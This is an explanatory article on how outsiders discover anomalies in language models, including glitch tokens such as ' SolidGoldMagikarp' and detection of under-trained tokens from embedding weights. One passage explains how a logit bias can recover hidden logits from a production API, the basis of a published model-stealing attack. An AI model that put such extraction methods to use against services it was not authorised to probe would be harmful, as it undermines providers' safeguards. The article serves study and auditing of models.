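# How access to weights, embeddings and log-probabilities lets outsiders discover anomalies in language models

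## What can an outsider see of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next chunk is. A chatbot uses such a model repeatedly, picking a chunk and adding it to the text each time, until the answer is complete. Companies and research institutes train these models by adjusting a very large set of numbers (the *weights*, or parameters) until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so a model can have properties that its developer never intended and may not know about.

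An *anomaly* is a behaviour or internal feature that you would not expect from a model's intended use and published description. *Outsiders*, meaning people who do not work for the model's developer, have found many of them. These outsiders include hobbyists, independent researchers, academics and trainees in research programmes. Some models cannot repeat certain strings, of which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known. Some have spam in the list of text chunks they work with. Some paid services run a different model from the one they name.

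How an outsider finds an anomaly depends on the access the developer allows. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, though the developer may keep the training text private. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through the developer's app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the model and get text back. Sometimes a licensed host runs the API.

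### One prompt, from text to token

A *tokenizer* first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into *tokens*, chunks of text that each have a number. A typical tokenizer would split this prompt into "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space belonging to the word after it. The tokenizer's full list of tokens is its *vocabulary*. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma has 256,000.

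Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a body of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats. The paper's toy dictionary contains "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges produce the tokens "low" and a word-ending "er", which together can represent "lower", a word not in the dictionary. The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, so the designer sets it by choosing when to stop.

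Merging leaves behind tokens that later merges always turn into longer ones. In a footnote, Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which had become "safeguard" everywhere in their text. They found no such leftover tokens in their test data and thought the problem was easy to fix. It turned out to matter more in large models, because developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller body of text than they use for the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, left over from the longer " TheNitromeFan". A token that was rare or absent in the model's own training text is an *under-trained token*. If it makes the model behave strangely, people call it a *glitch token*.

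The model receives each token as a number, not as letters, and uses that number to look up a row in the *embedding matrix*, or E_in, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million in all. Every token has a row, including under-trained ones.

The five vectors then pass through the layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum, in which each layer computes an update to every vector and adds it on. Part of a layer, the attention block, brings in information from earlier positions, which is how information about " France" can reach the position of " is". Another part, the feed-forward block, works on each position alone. The numbers that the model computes along the way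 are its *activations*, which, unlike its weights, are computed anew for each prompt.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at " is" by the *unembedding matrix* (E_out, or W), which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called its *logit*. Some models use the same matrix for E_in and E_out, which are then called "tied". The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program then draws one token, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the whole computation again.

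### The last step with a vocabulary of four

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with invented logits of 4, 2, 1 and −1. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The total here is 65.07. A *log-probability*, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the resulting probability.

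| Token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability if " banana" gets a bias of +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 4 | 54.60 | 0.839 | −0.18 | 0.256 |
| " Lyon" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | −2.18 | 0.035 |
| " the" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | −3.18 | 0.013 |
| " banana" | −1 | 0.37 | 0.006 | −5.18 | 0.696 |

*Temperature* controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution (" Paris" falls to 0.60 and " banana" rises to 0.05) and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Division by zero is impossible, so at temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest logit, and the answer is " Paris" every time. The answer would be the same if " Paris" had a probability of 0.3 and the next most likely token 0.29, so text generated at temperature 0 doesn't show how close the probabilities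 were.

Sampling at temperature 1 reveals the margin slowly. An outsider would see " banana" about once in 177 answers and would need several times that many answers to estimate its probability with any confidence.

A top-2 logprob list is much quicker for the tokens that appear on it. One request returns " Paris" at −0.18 and " Lyon" at −2.18. These convert to probabilities of 0.839 and 0.114, so the outsider also knows that the remaining tokens share about 0.047, but not which tokens those are or how they divide it. The list also gives the exact gap between the two logits, which is 2, because softmax lowers every logit by the same amount (here 4.18, the logarithm of 65.07) to make the logprob.

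A *logit bias* is a number that the user asks the API to add to one token's logit before the softmax. A bias of −100 on " Paris" effectively bans it, and " Lyon" then comes up about 71% of the time. An outsider can also use a bias to measure, in one request, a token that was not on the original top-2 list. A bias of +6 on " banana" raises its logit from −1 to 5, which puts " banana" first on the list with a log-probability of −0.36 and " Paris" second with −1.36. " banana" leads by 1 with a bias of 6, so without the bias its logit is 5 below that of " Paris", which matches the actual logits of −1 and 4.

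The trick works only if the API applies the logit bias before computing the logprobs it returns. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) gave the formula for such APIs, which were common at the time, and used it to build an attack. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

### What each kind of access exposes

The text that a chat app user sees depends on the model, any instructions the company places in front of the user's message, and any filters on the input or output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A strange answer in an app may come from the instructions or a filter rather than the weights.

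An API removes some of those layers and adds controls. Some APIs accept a *prefill*, text the user writes as the start of the model's answer, so an outsider can make the model continue a sentence it would never have begun. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's chat API, lists a temperature between 0 and 2, a logit bias between −100 and 100 for chosen tokens, and up to 128 answers per request. According to the page, support for these settings varies by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models, so an outsider cannot count on any of them being available. The logit bias also takes token numbers rather than words, so an outsider needs the tokenizer to know which numbers to send.

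If the API returns logprobs, the outsider sees part of the probability table as well as the drawn token. OpenAI limits the list to the 20 most likely tokens per position and gives any token outside it a placeholder value of −9999.0. Twenty is a small part of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned every logit. Even this partial list is much more useful than plain text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that logprobs let an evaluator estimate the distribution of a model's performance directly instead of rebuilding it from samples.

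A published tokenizer is a file that an outsider can study without any access to the model. They can list every token, see how any string splits, and pick out tokens that look like scraps or junk. The file does not show how the model reacts to those tokens.

With the full weights, an outsider can inspect nearly everything in the France example. The download includes E_in and E_out, and anyone who runs the model can record the activations at every layer, change them and watch the effect. No company filters the output, and every logprob is available because the program computes every logit. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers grant access to generative AI, notes that interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires weights.

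Outsiders may legally download the largest open-weight models, but most don't own enough hardware to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a software library and a shared computing service that let researchers experiment remotely on the internals of such models. The service does not cover closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, although its design would technically allow a company to offer the same kind of access to them.

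A model's weights do not include the text it was trained on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that even auditors who can view the weights, source code and training procedure typically do not get the training data. A few developers publish both weights and training data. Land and Bartolo could therefore compare a token's row in the matrices of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the number of times that token appeared in training. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for most models.

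Researchers often divide access to a model into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information) and white-box (everything inside the model), but they define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data, as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access and a near equivalent in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Both papers class logprobs as grey-box, along with activations if an API exposes them, though the two let an outsider do very different things. It is therefore safer to name the specific kind of access than to rely on these labels.

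Having one of these kinds of access also doesn't guarantee having the lesser ones. OpenAI publishes the tokenizers of its closed models, which Land and Bartolo used. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has documented its tokenizers much less, so outsiders can start with quite different information about two closed models with similar APIs. Charnock and colleagues treat knowledge of the training data as a separate dimension from access to the model, and *Beyond Release* describes how developers grant access component by component and to differing depths.

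Querying a company's live service can show what it is doing today, which a copy of the model's weights cannot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes this point in favour of black-box audits, because repeated queries show how the system behaves in practice. When the anomaly is in the service, for instance because a host has swapped one model for another, the weights are useful for comparison, but somebody still has to query the service.

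### Noticing, confirming, explaining

A discovery can involve coming across a problem, establishing that it exists and diagnosing it, so it is hard to say whether the discovery as a whole needed the weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish the last two steps, arguing that black-box tests can only establish that a problem exists, while deeper access gives a clearer diagnosis.

*Noticing* means having a reason to suspect a particular input, token or feature. Someone with only text access needs luck or patience to notice an anomaly, because they have to type the right input. Testing each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 with one request is feasible in a weekend, but testing every ordered pair of tokens would take ten billion requests. An outsider with the weights can sometimes spot an odd row in a matrix before anyone has seen the model behave oddly.

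*Confirming* means showing that the oddity is repeatable and that chance or one peculiar wording did not produce it. *Explaining* means understanding its cause well enough to predict something not yet observed, and then observing it. Different people often do the three steps, sometimes years apart and with different access to the model.

For each step, one can then ask whether it would have failed with less access. Logprobs may reduce a thousand requests to one, but a step that would have succeeded without them did not depend on them. This test requires judgement, because the slower method can be so expensive that nobody would have used it. The answer should therefore include what the slower method would have cost.

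An invented case shows how the test works. Larch is an open-weight model whose developer also runs a chat app and an API, and has published the training text. Ines, a hobbyist, asks the app for a poem about a river, and the poem ends with the phone number of a plumber in Leeds. She has noticed an anomaly using only the chat app, which gives the least access to the model.

She then requests 200 poems about rivers and 200 about mountains through the API, at temperature 1. Nine river poems end with the number and no mountain poem does. If the subject made no difference, all nine would be river poems less than once in 500 tries, so she considers the effect confirmed. This test needs only the output text, so she could also have typed all 400 requests into the app, though more slowly. With a prefill ending in "Call" and a list of log-probabilities, a few requests would have been enough to show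 how likely the first digit was.

Ines can't tell from the answers why the number appears. The company may be inserting advertisements, or the model may have learned the number in training, and more answers of the same sort would fit both explanations. She downloads the weights and runs Larch on her own machine, where the company can't insert anything, and the number turns up at about the same rate. Without the weights, she could at best have guessed at the cause.

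Ines now knows that the number is in the model, but not how it got there. She searches the training text and finds a page of river poems, copied across about 3,000 websites, with the plumber's advertisement at the bottom. She could not have found this page by studying the weights alone. She can test her explanation by asking Larch for poems in the style of other pages that carry the same advertisement. Settling the question would require retraining Larch without those pages, and few outsiders have the computers for that.

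## Which kinds of access did the discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp" need?

Ines went from a chat app to the weights. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous, went the other way, and they weren't looking for anomalies. In January 2023 they were trainees at SERI-MATS, a programme that introduces newcomers to AI safety research. Their post on the discussion site LessWrong, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), described how another project led them to the token.

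Rumbelow and Watkins wanted a method for finding the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen word. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust the pixels of a random picture to maximize the score for "goldfish". Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embedding vectors instead and kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens. This requires an open-weight model, because the method calculates how each small change to the input would affect the output. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI that has the same 50,257 tokens (plus some padding).

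### Strange neighbours in the embedding matrix

The method works only if tokens with related meanings have nearby rows in the embedding matrix. To see how the rows were arranged, the pair grouped them with *k-means*, a standard procedure that starts with arbitrary centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This step required access only to E_in.

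Many of the groups made sense. To see what a group had in common, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest its centre, and they kept finding the same few strings, whatever the group was about. Some were control characters, and others were long and unfamiliar, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Oddly, these tokens rarely belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest.

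The researchers first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the smallest vectors, meaning those closest to zero. They then guessed that the tokens lay close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 token vectors. This held up very well in GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the centroid and tokens were 1.003 away on average.

A simplified calculation shows why such a token would be near the centre of almost every group. Suppose that ordinary tokens all lie at distance 1 from the centroid, and that the tokens in one group have an average cosine similarity of 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The centre of a large group is then about √0.2 ≈ 0.45 from the centroid and about √0.8 ≈ 0.89 from a typical member of the group. A token at the centroid is therefore about twice as close to the group's centre as the group's members are. It still doesn't join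 the group, because the strange tokens form their own groups, whose centres are even closer to it. A LessWrong commenter, justin_dan, pointed out that this is a known effect called *hubness*, in which a few points in a space with many dimensions become near neighbours of a great many others.

In their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported that the pattern also held for GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2, but reversed in GPT2-xl, the largest. The tokens nearest the centroid of GPT2-xl are everyday ones such as " It" and " That", and the strange tokens are among the farthest away. If they had started with GPT2-xl, looking up the tokens nearest to each centre might have shown them nothing odd.

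Even in GPT2-small, distance from the centroid separates weird tokens from ordinary ones poorly. Four tokens later listed as weird, including "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy", are among the 20 farthest from its centroid. The distance was useful for starting a search, but it could not have produced a complete list. Land and Bartolo later built more reliable tests from the weights.

### What the strings did to ChatGPT and GPT-3

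A web search for the strings turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182", and with most of the other strange tokens it stopped after the opening quotation mark. It reliably did the same when they regenerated the responses. They needed only text access for this step, but they already had a list of strings to try.

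ChatGPT had no temperature setting and was changing from day to day, so the researchers switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model was closed, but OpenAI offered it through its API and a web page called the Playground. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string.

Some answers were evasions such as "I can't hear you". Others were a different word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". The model produced "You're a jerk." for "StreamerBot". Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, recalls saying "please" in every prompt, then adding "immediately!" to see whether a ruder tone mattered. With the token " petertodd", the model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" in capital letters separated by hyphens. He searched for the sentence online and found no source.

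Many of the tokens also produced different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the answer should not change. " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Adding many numbers in parallel can give slightly different results from one run to the next, which matters only if the top two logits are almost equal. One different token early in an answer then changes the rest. On their account, near-ties are common after an unfamiliar token because no next token is clearly the most likely. They did not test this, though log-probabilities from the API would have shown how close the top tokens were.

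API access also let them check the whole vocabulary. They asked davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A program then discarded every token that the model had repeated correctly, ignoring differences such as capital letters and quotation marks. They gave the remaining few thousand tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asking it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and it failed to repeat 374 of the tokens correctly.

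They classed about 133 of the 374 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", for example, but with some coaxing it would produce these strings inside a longer answer. They acknowledged that the boundary was a matter of judgement. They soon extended the weird list to 141, and two tokens on it, " Leilan" and "aterasu", are also on the confused list.

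The search could find only tokens that a model fails to repeat, so it would have missed a token that the model repeats correctly but misinterprets.

### Back to the open models

Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange strings in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but GPT-3 gave the strangest answers when prompted with them. The "please repeat" prompts mostly produced blander evasions from the two open models, although GPT2-xl's output occasionally included a claim to be the most powerful being in the universe. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so their failure to repeat a string was only weak evidence that the string was anomalous.

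The pair therefore used a *three-shot* prompt, which gives the model three examples of a task to continue. Each prompt showed "Turntable", " expectation" and "215" being copied, then gave the string to copy. They tested 85 strange tokens and, for comparison, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Strange tokens in the embedding matrix | Strange tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
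|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | mostly near the centroid | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | far from the centroid | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | near the centroid | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more informative comparison. GPT-J copied all 100 of them, so it could handle unseen text made of familiar tokens, but it failed on four out of five strange tokens.

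Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, which would explain why GPT2-xl did best. A commenter thought GPT-J might do badly because its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate. GPT2-small uses one matrix for both and did no better, so a model can score low without separate matrices. Scores from only three models, which also differ in size and training, aren't enough to establish why the scores differ.

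### Why the vocabulary contained strings the model had hardly seen

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the text used to build the tokenizer differed from the text used to train the models. Many of the strings seem to come from the back ends of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), Reddit threads (" RandomRedditorWithNo") or computer game logs. If OpenAI built the vocabulary from web pages that included such text and then trained the models on more carefully chosen text, a string could be common enough to get its own token but almost never appear in the training text.

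Readers and the authors traced some of the strings to their sources. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were Reddit usernames. " attRot" is a variable in the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

Others are leftovers from merging, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues noticed. Rumbelow and Watkins found families of strange tokens nested inside one another, such as "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which are numbered 40240, 40241 and 40242. GPT-2's tokenizer numbers its merged tokens in the order it made them, so it made these three one after another, as you would expect if the shorter strings hardly ever occurred outside the longest one. Anyone with the vocabulary file could have spotted this without a model.

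The training procedure explains why rarity does so much damage. In a model with separate matrices, a token's row in E_in changes only when the token appears in a prompt. If it never appears, the row never learns to represent anything, and the layers never learn to deal with it. A token's row in the unembedding matrix changes all the time. In the simplest form of training, each step changes it as follows:

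$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Here $w_i$ is the row for token $i$, $h$ is the model's last internal vector, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the token, $y_i$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. For a token that never occurs, $y_i$ is always 0, so every step moves its row a little further from $h$ and lowers its logit, until the model almost never predicts it. McCormick (2025), drawing on a notebook by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, notes that GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against every token, and that " SolidGoldMagikarp" has one of the most negative.

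So a request to repeat such a token fails both because the model can't tell which token it has received and because it has learned never to produce that token.

Some of the strange tokens were rare in the training data but not absent, and this showed in the answers when a commenter asked text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, for words associated with each one. For " gmaxwell", the name of a Bitcoin developer, the model correctly gave words about Bitcoin. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it gave "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate" and similar words, as if the token meant "distribute".

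Nanda supported the explanation in the comments under the first post, but thought the clustering results were partly an artefact. GPT-2's matrices are tied, so each token has the same row for input and output. If a token never appears in training, its row is shaped only by the model learning not to predict it, and the model then uses that row when the token is given as input. He had heard from someone who worked on GPT-3 that its matrices were separate, so he expected its embeddings to look quite different. He also reported that 99 of GPT-2's tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the model's training text, which was the most direct evidence for the mismatch.

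Nanda's objection is sound for GPT-2, but tying can't fully explain the clustering, because the strange tokens are also tightly bunched in GPT-J, whose matrices are separate. Their rows in GPT-J lie within about 0.15 of the centroid, which Watkins later placed about 1.7 from the origin. Rows that had kept their random starting values would normally be more scattered. Rumbelow and Watkins said they had no good argument for why the tokens gathered near the centroid.

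The discovery did not require access to GPT-3's weights. The two researchers got a list of suspect tokens from open models related to GPT-3. These tokens also caused anomalies in GPT-3 because it had GPT-2's vocabulary and, presumably, a similar gap between the text used to build its tokenizer and the text used to train it.

### What the closed matrices kept hidden

The open models could not help with another oddity in GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of davinci-instruct-beta's answers to their prompts contained the string " newcom". When asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", the model once answered "You said ' newcom'," and it answered another prompt with "You are a newcommer." The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also came up repeatedly, though less often. " newcom" is an ordinary token that GPT models repeat without trouble.

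A commenter suggested that these fragments came from software that trims the endings off words. Watkins replied that it was easy to see how they had become tokens, but that this did not explain why the model kept producing them when asked for something else.

He and Rumbelow wondered whether " newcom" had some special position among GPT-3's embeddings. With GPT-3's E_in, they could have measured how close the row for " newcom" was to the rows for the strange tokens. When they tried this on the three open models, they found strange tokens near " newcom", but because of hubness, strange tokens were also near almost every other token. The open models also did not produce " newcom" when prompted with the strange tokens. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's E_in, so the question stayed open.

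Watkins spent much of the following year on a similar puzzle. When he asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it usually wrote about something else. In 2,000 attempts, 1,042 poems mentioned " Leilan" and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". He came to suspect that the embedding of " petertodd" happened to point in a direction that stands for something like a villain, and the embedding of " Leilan" in one that stands for something like a mother goddess. He offered this as a vague hypothesis, which he could not test without GPT-3's embeddings.

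Another commenter told text-davinci-003 that the strange tokens were a coded language and asked for a sentence in it. The model produced a boastful sentence about being a powerful entity. Watkins suggested trying random strings instead. The commenter ran the prompt with no tokens at all and got a sentence about being a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential. The wording of the prompt was enough to produce that kind of answer, so such answers may reveal little about the tokens. This check needed only text access.

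### Could a chat user have found the tokens?

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the strings through the embedding matrix, but they could have found them with less access. A reader scrolling through GPT-2's published vocabulary would have come across " SolidGoldMagikarp" and might have wondered about it. Someone apparently did. On 2 February 2023, three days before the first LessWrong post, the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) named " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a favourite, credited another user, @nabla_theta, and invited readers to try to make GPT-3 repeat it. The poster was already using such tokens to tell OpenAI's models apart. The thread doesn't mention clustering, though news of Watkins's results could have spread from the London office where he had been showing them to colleagues since January.

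Someone with the vocabulary and a chat window could have checked every token by hand. At one message a minute, testing all 50,257 tokens in lists of 50 would take 1,006 messages, or about 17 hours, while testing them one at a time would take about 840 hours. The API automated this check. Lists would have been less reliable as a first pass, since a model can make ordinary mistakes on 50 tokens at once, but retesting the failures would have removed most of the false alarms.

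Having only chat access, without the vocabulary, makes the discovery much harder. A user would have to type one of fewer than 150 strings by chance, and most of them are scraps of code or the names of obscure accounts. Some people must have done so. A programmer pasting in code for a Kerbal Space Program add-on, for example, could have hit " attRot", but a strange reply would have looked like an ordinary chatbot mistake. Noticing a pattern would take several such strings, and they have nothing in common that an ordinary user could see. ChatGPT had been public for about two months when Rumbelow and Watkins described the failure as previously undocumented.

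The published tokenizer mattered most for noticing the tokens, and with the embedding matrix the two researchers didn't have to guess which of the tokenizer's 50,257 entries to try. Text access was enough to confirm the behaviour, except that seeing answers vary at temperature 0 required the API's temperature setting. Explaining the behaviour took the tokenizer, knowledge of how training works and, for GPT-2, public text close to its training data. For GPT-3 the explanation remained a strong inference, because OpenAI had published neither the model's weights nor its training text.

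### Losing the models

On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched and could now repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" without difficulty. Watkins later came to think it more likely that OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a model with a newer tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens than that it had fixed the problem in response to the publicity. The newer tokenizer would split the old strings into ordinary pieces, so a chat user would see the same improvement as from a deliberate fix.

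The API model also changed. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta gave the same obscene insult every time it was asked to repeat "?????-?????-". When Watkins tried the prompt again late that year, the model gave the insult in about 3% of runs and otherwise repeated the string correctly. His earlier conclusion that GPT-3 was incapable of repeating the string was no longer true of the model he could access. OpenAI had not changed the model's name, and Watkins could only guess what had happened to it.

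At least one person online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had invented their results. This didn't worry him at first, because anyone could check by running the prompts in the Playground. After OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the GPT-3 models, he decided to make screen recordings of the most striking answers, and in doing so discovered that some of them had changed.

OpenAI (2023) gave six months' notice of the shutdown, explaining that it was investing more in its chat API and wanted to use its computing capacity better. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of withdrawn products, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for several models, including the original davinci and text-davinci-003. OpenAI recommended replacing davinci with a newer base model, davinci-002, which it later scheduled for shutdown in September 2026.

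In the last days, Watkins wrote 4,608 variants of his request about " petertodd", from polite requests for a haiku to demands for a warning, and recorded the five most likely next tokens for each. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" led, with average scores of about 0.22 each, but he learned no more about the cause from this. He asked OpenAI to keep GPT-3 available to researchers, and to publish its token embeddings even if it kept the rest of the weights private. He argued that GPT-2 and GPT-J were too small to show the effects reliably, and the base version of GPT-4 was not open to outsiders.

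Anyone can still download GPT-2 and GPT-J and repeat the clustering and the three-shot tests, but outsiders can no longer run the prompts that made the tokens famous. For those, they have to rely on saved answers, screen recordings and the discoverers' spreadsheets.

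## How can under-trained tokens be found from the weights?

Rumbelow and Watkins began their 2023 search with distance from the centroid, but that measure was misleading in GPT2-xl. Land and Bartolo wanted a test that would work on any open-weight model. They worked out what training does to a token's rows in E_in and E_out if the token never appears in the text, then searched real models for rows like these. Training affects the two matrices differently, so the right test depends on whether a model keeps them separate or ties them.

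### An unused input row shrinks

The training text never updates an unused token's row in E_in, but standard training recipes also apply *weight decay*, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The text keeps restoring the weights that the model needs, and the others fade. Nothing restores the row of an unused token, so after $T$ steps its length is

$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

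where $e^{(0)}$ is the row's random starting value, $\eta_t$ is the step size at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this formula on OLMoE, an open model with public training data. OLMoE was trained with a decay strength of 0.1 and a largest step size of 0.0004. At that step size, a row with nothing to restore it would halve in length about every 17,000 steps. The formula predicts that such a row shrinks to a few trillionths of its starting length over the whole run. Of the model's 251 rows close to zero, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths.

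None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, and every token that did occur had a row length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than a ten-thousandth of what OLMoE trained on, so the 251 tokens could still have occurred in the rest. The nearly equal lengths of their rows are better evidence that they didn't, because any occurrence would have made a token's row change differently from the others.

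### Unused output rows drift in one direction

Under the update rule given earlier, each training step pushes all unused tokens' rows in E_out a little away from the model's last internal vector. These pushes would cancel out if the vectors pointed equally in every direction, but the vectors share a common component. Land and Bartolo explain that training rewards a model for giving unused tokens a probability of zero whatever the text says. The model can do so by keeping a constant component in its last internal vector and giving the unused rows the opposite of that component, which always lowers their logits.

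Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, observed the drift in a small model they trained on Wikipedia text. Early in training, the rows of the rarest 20% of tokens moved away from the rest as a group, and the other rows then started to follow. The team wanted to improve generated text, and found that freezing the rare rows made the model slightly better at predicting frequent tokens.

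A tied model uses the same row for a token's input embedding and its output weights. Output-side training updates keep an unused token's row at a normal length, so the length doesn't reveal that the token is under-trained. In some models the relation reverses, and under-trained tokens have longer rows. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest output rows in GPT-2, which is tied, belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

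### The two indicators

For a model with separate matrices, Land and Bartolo rank the tokens by the length of their rows in E_in, which has $d$ columns:

$$\|E_{in}[i]\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} E_{in}[i,j]^2}$$

The shortest rows are the most suspicious. For a tied model, they first average the output rows of a set $U$ of tokens that are sure to be unused, and then measure how far the direction of each row is from that average:

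$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{k \in U} E_{out}[k] \qquad\qquad D(i) = 1 - \frac{E_{out}[i] \cdot \bar{u}}{\|E_{out}[i]\|\,\|\bar{u}\|}$$

$D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors with the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. A small value suggests that a token is under-trained. The person running the test has to supply the set $U$. Many models have padding rows that belong to no token, or placeholders that the developer reserved and never used, and these can serve as $U$. If a model has neither, the tester has to guess which tokens in the vocabulary belong in $U$.

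Suppose each row had only two numbers and the vocabulary contained " river", the rarer " quokka", and "xqListVw", a scrap of code that never appeared in training. Suppose also the average unused row in the tied version of the model is (−0.8, −0.6).

| Token | Row in E_in, separate matrices | Length | Row in the shared matrix, tied | Length | Cosine distance from (−0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
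| " river" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| " quokka" | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| "xqListVw" | (0.0003, 0.0004) | 0.0005 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0.04 |

With separate matrices, the length of 0.0005 identifies "xqListVw". In the tied model, its row is exactly as long as that of " river", and ranking by length would put " quokka" first. Cosine distance identifies the right token. For example, the distance for " river" is 1 − (0.6 × −0.8 + 0.8 × −0.6) = 1.96, since both vectors have length 1.

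Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 repositories of open-weight models to test how much the distinction matters. They looked for input rows with a length below one millionth for tokens that ordinary text can produce. Of the 190 repositories with separate matrices, 67 had at least one such row, while none of the 101 with tied matrices did. The affected tokens included pieces of Telugu and Basque words in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1.

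### Confirming the candidates

A short row suggests that a token is under-trained but doesn't prove it. For each model, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that the indicator ranked as most suspicious and prompted the model to repeat each one, using three different wordings. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% with all three. They could read this probability directly because they ran the models themselves.

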